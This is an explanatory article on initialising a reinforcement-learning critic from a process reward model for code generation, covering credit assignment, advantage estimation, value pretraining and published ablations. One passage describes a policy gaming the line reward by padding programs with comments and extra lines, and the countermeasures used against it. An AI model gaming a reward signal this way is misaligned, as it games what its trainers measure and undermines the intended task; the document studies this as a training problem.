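# Initialising a reinforcement-learning critic from a process reward model, and the credit-assignment problem in sequence generation

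## What are credit assignment, critics and process reward models?

Initialising a critic from a process reward model is a technique for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts towards those that scored well. The critic is a network that estimates, part-way through an output, how likely that output is to succeed. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed the technique for models that write programs. The critic starts with the weights of a process reward model, a network that has already learned to judge a program line by line. They hypothesised that this would ease the credit-assignment problem, which is working out which parts of a long output deserve the credit or blame for its final score.

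### A program as a sequence of decisions

Suppose we ask a language model to write a function that returns True if a list of numbers contains a negative number and False otherwise. It produces these five lines.

```
1  def has_negative(xs):
2      for x in xs:
3          if x < 0: return True
4          return False
5      return False
```

Line 4 is indented one level too far, which puts it inside the loop. The function therefore stops after the first number, returns False for a list that holds 3 and then −1, and fails the tests. Lines 1 to 3 could begin a correct solution and line 5 could end one, but after writing line 4 the model can only fix the program by defining the whole function again. Dai and colleagues illustrate their method with a five-step program of the same shape, which can still be completed correctly after the third step but not after the fourth.

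A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes this in the usual reinforcement-learning terms. The state s_t is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the output written so far. The action a_t is the next token. The policy, π_θ(a_t | s_t), is the language model itself, with weights θ, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next state is the prefix with the chosen token added, so the current state and action fully determine it. A rollout is a completion that the model samples from a prefix.

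After each token comes a reward r_t. For programs, every r_t is 0 except the last. That last one is the outcome reward, which Dai and colleagues set to 1 if the program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward from a given point to the end:

```
G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …
```

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that work on language models almost always sets γ to 1, because the reward is for the whole output and there is no good reason to count early tokens for less. Many training runs also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model. The return then includes these penalties, but the example leaves them out.

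### The policy gradient, values and advantages

Training adjusts the weights so that the expected return goes up. The direction of the adjustment is the policy gradient:

```
g = E[ Σ_t Ψ_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]
```

E is an average over outputs that the policy samples, and Σ_t sums over the tokens in each output. The term with ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which to move the weights to make token a_t more likely after prefix s_t. Ψ_t is a number that scales this move, so a positive value makes the token more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Differentiating the expected total reward therefore gives the average of the total reward multiplied by the gradient of that sum. In the simplest version, Ψ_t is the total reward, which is the same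 for every token.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several other choices of Ψ_t that give the same gradient on average with less noise. One drops the rewards that came before the token, since the token cannot have caused them. Another also subtracts a baseline, which is any number that depends on the prefix and not on the token chosen. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and the baseline's contributions cancel on average.

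The natural baseline is the value, the expected return from a prefix if the current policy finishes the output:

```
V(s_t) = E[ G_t | s_t ]
```

With a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalties, the value is the probability that the current policy will turn this prefix into a program that passes. It depends on both the prefix and the policy. The same three lines have a higher value when a strong model is completing them than when a weak one is, and their value changes as the model learns.

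Write Q(s_t, a_t) for the expected return once the policy has chosen token a_t. The advantage of the token is the difference, A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), or how much better the token is than what the policy would do on average at that point. Schulman and colleagues note that setting Ψ_t to the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. Nobody knows the true advantage, though, so a training run has to estimate it, and the usual building block is the temporal-difference error:

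```
δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
```

δ_t is the reward just received plus the value of the new prefix, minus the value of the old one. Because adding a token to a prefix is deterministic, if V is correct, δ_t equals the advantage exactly. When V comes from a trained network, any errors in it directly affect δ_t.

Generalised advantage estimation, the subject of the 2015 paper, hedges against that by adding up later errors as well:

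```
Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …
```

Â_t is the estimated advantage of token t, and λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later terms get. At λ = 0, only δ_t remains, and the estimate relies entirely on V. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving G_t − V(s_t), the observed return minus the baseline. Schulman and colleagues prove that the estimate with λ = 1 introduces no bias, however inaccurate V is, but it has high variance. Any λ below 1 lowers the variance and introduces bias only where V is inaccurate. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

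### What PPO trains, and what the critic is for

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the training algorithm into which Dai and colleagues put their critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to get several updates out of one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. Each round, the current policy writes a batch of outputs, the tests or some other judge score them, and the algorithm estimates an advantage for every token. It then takes several gradient steps on

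```
E[ min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]
```

where ρ_t is the probability of the token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a change once the token has become 20 per cent likelier (for a positive advantage) or 20 per cent less likely (for a negative one).

The critic, also called the value model or value network, supplies V. In language-model training it is usually a second copy of a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it produces one number at each token instead of a distribution over words. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target computed from the returns, and the critic is no longer needed once training ends.

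In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count four large models in a standard PPO set-up: the policy, the critic, a reward model and the frozen reference copy. Only the policy and the critic are trained, and the critic roughly doubles the training computation. Many recent reasoning systems omit the critic for this reason.

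A common check on a critic is its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for:

```
explained variance = 1 − Var(G_t − V(s_t)) / Var(G_t)
```

A critic that predicts every return perfectly scores 1, and one that gives the same number for every prefix scores 0. A bad critic can score below 0. Even the true value function scores below 1 in the middle of an output, because a prefix with a value of 0.7 still leads to failure 30% of the time.

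Two methods can improve the critic before the policy begins to change. Value initialisation copies the weights of another trained model, here a process reward model, into the critic. Value pretraining keeps the policy fixed and fits the critic to the returns observed from the policy's outputs. A training run can use either or both.

### The credit-assignment problem

Minsky (1961) raised the credit-assignment problem for learning machines in general in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and the machine must somehow divide the credit among them. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect half a dozen later restatements and find that they agree with Minsky's informal notion, but that the exact mathematical meaning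 of "credit" remains unsettled. They define the problem as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They distinguish this temporal problem from the structural problem of deciding which weights inside a network deserve the credit. Schulman and colleagues point to a similar problem in psychology, the "distal reward problem", which Hull described in 1943.

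Credit assignment is a serious problem for language models because their outputs are long. Zhang puts a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem at around 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. When models use tools over many turns, the sequences run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each sequence still gets only one outcome reward. The gradient also gets noisier as sequences get longer, because the effect of any one token is mixed up with the effects of all the others.

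We can treat each line of the failed program as one action. In this example, which uses invented figures, the current policy solves the negative-number task half the time. Its chance of success is still 0.5 after line 1, because any solution would contain that line. The chance rises to 0.6 after line 2 and 0.7 after line 3, then drops to 0 after line 4. The table shows three ways of scoring the program's five lines.

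| Line | Value before | Value after | One score for the whole output | Correct critic, λ = 0 | Correct critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is the outcome reward of 0 minus the policy's average score of 0.5. It penalises every line equally, including those that did not cause the failure. Without the subtraction, every entry would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the failure. With a correct value function and λ = 0, line 4 gets the blame, lines 2 and 3 get a little credit for bringing the program closer to success, and line 5 gets nothing because the expected score was already 0. These entries still add up to −0.5, so the critic changes only how the blame is divided among the lines.

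The single score is right on average, but learning from it is slow. Under λ = 1, the score for line 3 is the observed return minus the value before the line. The program goes on to pass seven times out of ten, giving the line +0.4, and fails three times out of ten, giving it −0.6. The average is +0.1, which matches the λ = 0 column. A training run that could sample the same three lines hundreds of times would therefore reach the right answer without intermediate values, but real runs sample most prefixes only once. Zhang calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs, which seems fair.

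However, the values in the λ = 0 column are only as good as the critic. If the critic has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every prefix, lines 1 to 4 get 0 because the prediction never changes. Line 5 gets the whole −0.5, even though it is correct, because that is where the test result differs from the prediction. The critic's starting point could therefore matter, at least until training has corrected it.

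### Models that judge outcomes and models that judge steps

A reward model is a network trained to produce scores that people or tests would otherwise supply. An outcome reward model learns to score only the finished output. Lambert traces the idea to Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and trained "verifiers" to predict whether a solution was right. The verifiers made a prediction after every token, but every token in a solution had the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. In the example, all five lines would be labelled "wrong".

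A process reward model (PRM) scores each step and is trained on data with a label for each step. A step is naturally a line in code and usually a sentence or short paragraph of working in mathematics. Researchers labelled steps in mathematics partly because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and checking only the answer would reinforce that reasoning.

The first labels came from people. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared outcome and process supervision on mathematics problems and introduced the term "outcome-supervised reward model". In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had annotators label the individual steps of model-written solutions, and released the result as the dataset PRM800K. The dataset was mainly used to train models that pick the best of many answers, and it still is. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained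 a PRM on it and used the PRM to choose among 1,024 sampled answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition-style questions. The chosen answers were right 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a majority vote and 42.4 per cent for a single sample. A network trained on step labels evidently learns something about which solutions are correct.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and few people can check code or advanced mathematics line by line. Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with rollouts. It cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and measures how often the final answer is correct. A hard rollout label marks the prefix as positive if at least one of K rollouts succeeds, while a soft rollout label is the fraction of the K that succeed. Dai and colleagues applied hard labels to code, using unit tests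 to check the completions and binary search to find the line where the code goes wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for both annotators and known answers by training a PRM on a language model's own probabilities for where the first mistake lies.

Labelling steps with rollouts instead of annotators also changed what the labels measure, so the term "PRM" now has two meanings. Some researchers use it for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and others for one that predicts whether the output will eventually succeed, much like a value function. Gadetsky and colleagues specify that they mean the first. Lambert also warns that the three-way labels (correct, neutral, incorrect) do not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path.

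The two readings agree about line 4 but differ at line 5. A PRM that predicts success should give the program no chance after line 5, because the mistake in line 4 already guarantees failure. For a PRM that judges steps, the right score is less clear, because line 5 is correct in itself but follows a mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues label only the position of the first error because they consider correctness after that point ambiguous. The readings can also differ before any error. For example, a model may start with a sound but difficult approach that it almost never manages to finish. Every line is then correct, but the chance of success stays close to zero.

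A critic needs the second reading, because a value predicts eventual success. This favours initialising a critic from a PRM trained on rollout labels rather than annotator labels. Even so, a PRM's labels are fixed once collected, and come from whichever policy wrote the rollouts. The targets for a critic normally come from the current policy's outputs and, as Lambert points out, shift as that policy changes.

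## How is a critic usually initialised, and what goes wrong?

Engineers almost always initialise a language model's critic from a network already trained on text, usually the policy or an outcome reward model, rather than from random weights. There are good reasons for both choices, but either can ruin a training run within its first steps.

### Copying the policy or copying a reward model

The policy normally begins as a supervised model, which is a language model fine-tuned on example answers. When engineers copy it to make a critic, they add an output layer, called a value head, with random weights. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, reason that scoring a single token takes basic language ability, which the supervised model has. Making the copy also takes no extra work. The practice continues in *Le Critique* (2026), whose critics are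 copies of the base policy with random value heads. However, such a network has not been trained to score anything, so its first predictions are arbitrary.

The other option comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an outcome reward model already exists because it supplies the reward. Annotators pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and training minimises

```
−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )
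```

where r is the model's score, x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Each score comes from the last token of the answer.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, attribute the habit of initialising the critic from the reward model to an "apparent similarity", since both produce one number about a response. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give the practical reason that the policy gets better gradients at the start and drifts less during training. The copied critic also starts with the right answer at the last token, because the reward model's score there is the reward the critic has to predict. The reward model's size can be a constraint. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*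 (2022), OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, partly because 175-billion-parameter versions trained less stably, which made them less suitable for initialising the critic.

### Early comparisons of the two

Published comparisons disagree on whether to initialise the critic from the reward model or the supervised model. In preliminary runs for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, copying the reward model "worked much better" for raising the reward. Zheng and colleagues tried both with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, and the two converged to similar results, differing only in numerical stability early in training.

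The developers of InternLM2, a family of open models from 2024, got more mixed results. They initialised the critic from the reward model's weights, except for the output layer, and trained it alone for 50 iterations before updating the policy. In the first few iterations of PPO, its losses were higher than those of a critic copied from the supervised model. After about 20 iterations, its losses were consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. The developers suggested that the early losses reflected a difference between scoring answers and predicting values, and that the later improvement came from a better representation of what makes an answer good.

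In all three cases the reward model also supplied the rewards, so a critic copied from it started with an advantage in predicting them. *Tulu 3* (2024) contains a fairer test, in which the reward came from checking answers to GSM8K problems. Copying the critic from a general-purpose reward model gave the highest test score, and a higher average across other benchmarks than copying it from the policy's own starting checkpoint. This suggests that a reward model can give a critic useful knowledge even when the reward comes from elsewhere. But the test covered only one task, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and the policy improved with either critic.

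Zheng and colleagues had already questioned whether a reward model is a good starting point for a critic, because it scores the whole response while a critic has to give feedback at every step. They recommended pretraining the critic before PPO begins, and their final recipe initialised the critic from the reward model and then pretrained it.

### What a reward model outputs before the last token

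The loss above uses the network's output at only one position in each answer. PPO uses the critic's output at every position, including the earlier ones, where the network hasn't been trained to produce a meaningful number.

Huang and colleagues printed a reward model's output at each token of a short summary of a Reddit post. The scores begin at −4.87 and fall to −7.04 within the first few tokens. Over the last five positions they rise from −4.63 through −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24 to 0.65. The reward model was trained to score only the last position. For every policy and reward model they examined, the outputs before the last token were almost always negative, and a critic copied from the reward model starts with the same pattern.

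If this policy's summaries usually score around 0.65, a correct critic would give a value near 0.65 from the first token onwards and change it only when a token makes a good or bad summary more likely. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low early scores to incompleteness, because a network that has learned to judge finished answers treats a partial answer as a bad one.

### From low early scores to short outputs

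This matters more when responses are long. Yuan and colleagues applied PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons at length before answering competition mathematics problems. As soon as training started, the responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME fell. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so it did not favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found them too high, most of all for early tokens.

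For example, suppose a policy writes a 1,000-token response that earns 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the policy is right half the time. If no token changes those odds, the correct value is 0 throughout. The copied critic might instead start at −5 and climb evenly to 0, rising by 0.005 per token.

The reward is 0 until the end, and any penalty for drifting from the reference model is also 0, because the policy has not moved yet. The temporal-difference error is therefore just the change in the critic's output:

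```
δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) = 0.005
```

Every token gets this small bonus, whatever it is. Generalised advantage estimation then adds up the bonuses from here to the end. With λ at 0.95 and m tokens left to write, including the current one, the average advantage is

```
Â_t = 0.005 × (1 − 0.95^m) / (1 − 0.95)
```

This comes to 0.005 for the last token, 0.04 with ten tokens left and 0.1 for tokens far from the end. All of these should be 0. PPO therefore makes tokens more likely than it should, especially early ones. Many implementations also subtract the batch average from the advantages, which turns a below-average bonus into a penalty.

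In this example the bias levels off about 60 tokens from the end, because λ = 0.95 gives little weight to anything further ahead than that. If the bias keeps growing towards the start of a much longer response, the critic's scores must climb faster near the start than later.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to write less, but do not derive this last step. The same example suggests why it happens. Suppose the policy stops halfway, where the copied critic's output is −2.5, and receives a reward of −1 for failing to answer. The token that ends the response then has an advantage of −1 − (−2.5) = +1.5, compared with about +0.1 for continuing. With a correct critic, the advantage of stopping would be −1.

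### Value pretraining and a separate λ for the critic

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, value-calibrated PPO or VC-PPO, corrects the critic before the policy can learn from its mistakes. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy, for instance at the supervised model, and keep sampling responses from it.
2. At every token of each response, train the critic to predict the full return (λ = 1).
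3. Stop when the value loss and the explained variance have reached satisfactory levels. (The paper asks for both to be "sufficiently low", which must be a slip, since a good critic has high explained variance.)
4. Save the critic and load it at the start of the reinforcement-learning run.

The critic learns values this way because the average return after a prefix is the prediction that minimises squared error. When only correct answers earn a reward, this is close to how Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers. The mismatch therefore arises with reward models trained only at the last token. An outcome reward model trained at every token, as those verifiers were, would largely avoid it.

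VC-PPO also changes how the critic learns during PPO. Many implementations compute the critic's target by adding V(s_t) to the estimated advantage. With λ at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places earlier. Almost all of that target comes from the critic's own later predictions, so early errors are slow to disappear. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the critic, which makes the target the observed return, and keeps it at 0.95 for the policy, whose gradient is more sensitive to noise.

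When the policy's λ is below 1, errors in the values of later states bias the policy gradient, which is how the length collapse arises. Yuan and colleagues argue that plugging in any value function adds no bias, but this is too strong, because their algebra removes only the baseline V(s_t) and leaves the later values in the sum.

### How much each change contributes

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, built on this recipe a month later. It started the critic from a reward model, pretrained it for 50 steps and made several other changes to PPO. Both papers tested versions with parts of the method removed. The table gives average accuracy on AIME problems, in per cent.

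| Version | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

The VC-PPO column uses a context of 8,000 tokens. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares plain PPO at that length with VC-PPO at 16,000 tokens, so VC-PPO's score of 41.9 at 8,000 tokens is the fairer figure. GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, scored 35.8 at 8,000 tokens.

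VC-PPO's results do not isolate the effect of value pretraining, because no ablation removes only pretraining. The ablation without separate λ values probably used a λ of 1 for both the policy and the critic, since its score of 29.4 matches another run where the policy's λ was 1. If so, the gap between 29.4 and 41.9 measures the effect of the noise that a λ of 1 adds to the policy gradient, and the rise from 5.6 to 29.4 combines the effects of pretraining and full-return targets for the critic.

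*VAPO* tests the effect of value pretraining by removing it. The score falls from 60 to 11, the largest drop from removing any single component, and the responses collapse as they do under plain PPO. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 to 61, so chance is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap.

VAPO also lets the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

```
λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × l)
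```

This gives a λ of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so advantages in long responses depend more on the actual reward. Going back to a fixed λ lowers the score by 15 points.

Longer pretraining is not always better. Yuan and colleagues pretrained critics for 50, 100 and 150 steps and, at the same point in PPO, measured AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1. They attribute the decline to overfitting. That explanation is tentative, because there is only one score per setting and the results for 100 and 150 steps are almost the same when the policy gets 32 attempts at each problem.

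Both papers show that pretraining fixes a critic copied from a reward model when outputs are long. Neither reports results for a critic copied from the supervised model, so they do not show which copy is better after pretraining.

### Is pretraining teaching the critic, or only stopping it from doing harm?

Yuan and colleagues saw the critic's loss fall steeply and then slowly. They interpret the steep part as the critic finding the right range of outputs, and the slow part as learning which tokens are promising. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that getting the range right is enough to produce much of the benefit.

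*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains a model to operate phone apps. With a randomly initialised critic, the policy collapsed immediately. Returns in this setting lie between 0 and 1, and the critic's first outputs could fall well outside that range. Warming up the critic while the policy was frozen prevented the collapse. Initialising the critic to predict 0.1 for every prefix also prevented it and let the policy learn sooner, even though a constant prediction contains no information about the task.

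*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on Sokoban and FrozenLake, two grid puzzle games. Training the critic alone for 200 steps made learning faster and steadier. Replacing the critic's output with the batch's average return for the first 50 or 25 steps also helped. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about the critic's errors, that a critic with negative explained variance makes advantages noisier than the average return would.

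A new critic's explained variance can be far below zero. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in a computer terminal, using a critic with the same architecture as the policy. Without a warm-up, explained variance began at −33.6, meaning the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. In a run with a warm-up, explained variance never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs used different tasks and rewards, so the comparison is only rough. A better critic also did not always help the policy. In smaller trial runs, a higher learning rate for the critic raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat.

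The harm can be greater when the critic and the policy share most of their weights, as in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use search tools. There, a bad critic's early gradients damage the policy directly. Skipping the warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, by about 9 points.

A new value head causes another problem, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, trace to the gradients. Write h for the network's internal representation of a prefix, w for the weights of the head and e for the prediction error. The critic's prediction is w·h, and the gradients of half the squared error are

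```
for the head:              e · h
for the network below it:  e · w
```

Since w starts small and h does not, the head's gradient is much larger than the rest of the network's. Training usually scales down all gradients together when their combined size passes a threshold, so the head's large gradient makes the rest of the network learn too slowly. Shen and colleagues start the head with very small weights and raise the threshold from 1 to 10. They keep the λ of 1 for the critic and the length-dependent λ for the policy. They also keep value pretraining, but use responses from several policies of different strengths. Copying a better network does not remove the gradient problem if developers discard its output layer, as InternLM2's did.

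### What a process reward model might add

Value pretraining corrects the range of the critic's outputs fairly quickly. Learning which prefixes are promising is harder, because every token in a response has the same target and most prefixes appear only once. Ordinary PPO training does not reliably solve this either. In the experiments for VinePPO, a 2024 method, PPO critics ranked alternative next steps little better than chance.

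A process reward model has been trained on labels for partial outputs. If those labels come from several rollouts per prefix, each label is more informative about its prefix than a single return. A critic initialised from such a model should not give a program a low score merely because it is unfinished, and it might already recognise a line that has broken the program. The more closely its scores match the current policy's chances of success, the less pretraining it would still need.

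## What is the proposal to start the critic from a process reward model?

Dai and colleagues posted their proposal in October 2024, revised it in 2025 and presented it as a poster at New In ML, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They wanted to give the policy more to learn from than the test result, so they used their PRM in PPO in two ways. One is value initialisation, which they hypothesise "can enhance credit assignment and stabilize the learning process". The other is a line reward, which gives the policy a small reward at the end of each line based on the PRM's score.

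### Finding the line where a program goes wrong

The labels come from the policy's own attempts. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, Dai's team first ran ordinary PPO for about 300 steps. They saved the policy after 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps and had each of the four versions write five programs for every training problem.

Each line gets a hard rollout label of +1 or −1, instead of 1 or 0, based on up to K = 20 rollouts. *Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts from each step.

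Testing every line this way is expensive, so the method uses binary search, as Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, had done for mathematics. If a prefix can still lead to a correct program, so can every shorter version of it. The positive lines therefore all come before the negative ones, and the search only has to find the boundary. For a program of T lines that fails its tests, it works like this:

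```
good = 0, bad = T
while bad − good > 1:
    m = midpoint of good and bad, rounded up
    sample up to 20 completions of lines 1 to m
    if any completion passes every test:  good = m
    otherwise:                            bad = m
label lines 1 to good as +1 and the rest as −1
label comments as 0
```

In the paper's five-step example, the search starts at step 3. At least one completion from there passes, so steps 1 to 3 are good. The search then tries step 4, where every completion fails, so steps 4 and 5 are bad. These two tests take at most 40 rollouts, while testing all four unfinished prefixes would take up to 80.

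The longer the program, the more rollouts binary search avoids. A 16-line program, about the average in the training data, has 15 unfinished prefixes, and testing them all would take up to 300 rollouts. Binary search narrows 16 possible positions to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so it needs four tests and at most 80 rollouts. Luo and colleagues note that for M steps and k rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM. The total is still high, since the Qwen2.5 training set contained 165,000 programs, which at 80 rollouts each would take about 13 million.

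Luo and colleagues assume that the tests produce no false positives or false negatives. But weak unit tests can pass a wrong program, and all 20 rollouts can miss a correct ending that the policy rarely finds. Such a miss can mislabel more lines in a binary search than it would if rollouts were run from every line. Suppose the fatal mistake is in line 14 of 16, but all 20 rollouts from line 8 fail. The search then moves to the first half of the program and never checks lines 9 to 13, so lines 8 to 13 all wrongly get −1.

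The lines after the fatal one also get −1. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM only up to the first incorrect step, partly to keep down the cost of human labelling. Labels on the later lines are useful for a critic because its predictions should stay low after the mistake.

### From labels to a critic

Dai and colleagues settled on training the PRM only on labelled programs that fail as written but for which the search finds a prefix the policy can complete correctly. They reason that if every program for a problem passes, or every one fails, the PRM can learn only to recognise the problem.

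This selection could make the PRM a poor starting point for a critic. Every program in the set fails, so the last line of a finished program is never labelled +1. The PRM might therefore learn to lower its score as any program nears its end, but a critic also has to recognise programs that are about to pass.

The PRM learns by reducing the squared difference between its scores and the labels:

```
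loss = Σ over programs  Σ over lines m  ( R_φ(x, y^{≤m}) − l_m )²
```

Here x is the problem, y^{≤m} is the program up to line m, l_m is the label of that line, and R_φ is the score from a network with weights φ. PPO's critic has the same kind of output and loss, so the same network can serve as both the process reward model and the critic.

In the Qwen2.5 experiment, Dai's team took the critic from their ordinary PPO run and fine-tuned it on the line labels to make the PRM. Value initialisation then uses this PRM as the starting critic for a new run. Any benefit could therefore come from the line labels or from the earlier critic's training.

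The copied network is also not quite ready to serve as a critic. Its scores range from −1 to +1, while the return from the unit tests is 0 or 1. A hopeless prefix should have a value of 0, but an accurate PRM gives it −1. The PRM was also trained only at the ends of lines, which are about one token in eleven in the Qwen2.5 data. This gap is much smaller than for an outcome reward model trained only at the last token, and the earlier critic's training may help fill it, since that critic had to predict at every token.

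### The same model as a source of rewards

The line reward uses the PRM's scores directly. At the end of line m, the policy receives

```
w × R_φ(x, y^{≤m}) / T
```

where T is the number of lines in the response. The weight w is 0.25 if the program fails its tests and 0.025 if it passes. The unit-test reward of 1 or 0 still comes at the end. The larger weight gives the policy something to learn from when it fails, while the smaller one limits the incentive to please the PRM once the program is correct.

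Dividing by T, which Dai's team call length normalisation, guards against the policy earning more simply by writing more lines that the PRM scores positively. Without the division, at the weights above, a failed program with five more good lines than bad ones would earn 1.25, while a five-line program that passed would earn at most 1.125. With it, the line rewards for a failed program add up to between −0.25 and 0.25, and a passing program earns between 0.975 and 1.025 in total, so a failed program can never earn more than one that passes.

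Length normalisation did not stop the policy from padding its programs with comments. A correct comment is easier to write than correct code, and each one raised the average score. The method therefore gives comments a neutral label of 0. Lightman and colleagues also used a neutral label, but for ambiguous steps, such as a suggestion that is technically valid but poor.

The table shows how the neutral label changes the incentive. It gives the total line reward for two failed five-line programs, assuming the PRM reproduces the labels exactly and the policy adds five comments before the mistake.

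| Program | No comments | Comments labelled +1 | Comments labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal mistake in line 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Fatal mistake in line 2 | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.075 |

The neutral label weakens the incentive to pad programs with comments but does not remove it. Comments now lower the reward for the program that goes wrong at line 4 instead of raising it. They still slightly raise the reward for the program that goes wrong at line 2, because the extra lines dilute the penalties.

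Combining the line reward with value initialisation also changes what the critic has to predict, because the return from a prefix then includes the remaining line rewards as well as the test result. The remaining line rewards are small in total compared with the reward for passing, but they can matter for a program that is likely to fail.

Later papers focus more on the line reward than on value initialisation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *RM-RF* (2026), a paper on evaluating unit tests, both describe the work of Dai's team as a way to reward individual lines. *PRPO* (2026) describes adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward as common practice, and length normalisation produces that average.

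### Four claims behind the hypothesis

The hypothesis that a PRM gives PPO a critic that assigns credit better depends on four claims:

1. The labels approximate values, so they reflect how likely the current policy is to complete each prefix correctly.
2. The PRM learns the labels well enough to predict them for new programs.
3. The critic keeps what the PRM learned once PPO starts to update it.
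4. A better critic early in training improves the assignment of credit, and with it the policy.

Each of the four claims could fail while the others hold. Zhang argues that critics and PRMs remain proxies for credit until researchers check them against actual continuations. Researchers could check the first three claims this way by sampling many rollouts from a prefix and comparing their success rate with the label, the PRM's score and the critic's prediction. The main measure in Dai and colleagues' experiments is the finished policy's success rate, which tests all four claims together. If it does not improve, we cannot tell which claim failed.

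The labels may not approximate values. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) points out that hard labels overestimate the expected return. Comments are another problem because a label of 0 makes sense as their reward, but adding one barely changes a program's chance of passing. A critic that had learned these labels would lower its prediction for a promising program from near +1 to 0 at a comment, then raise it again at the next line of code. With λ = 0, the policy would receive a false penalty followed by a false bonus. About 16 per cent of the lines in the Qwen2.5 training data are labelled 0.

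An example in the paper shows how a PRM's scores can differ from binary-search labels. The task is to find the shortest password that does not appear inside any password on a forbidden list. The program reads the list, then defines a helper function and an incorrect main function. Binary search labels every line from the main function's header onwards −1. The PRM, which was not trained on this program, scores the header +0.87 and the next line +0.93 before its scores turn negative.

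The PRM's scores seem sensible as judgements of each line alone, since a function header does not commit the program to a mistake. But if the policy almost never writes a correct function after that header, the label is closer than the score to the value a critic needs. One example is not enough to tell how often the scores and labels disagree in this way.

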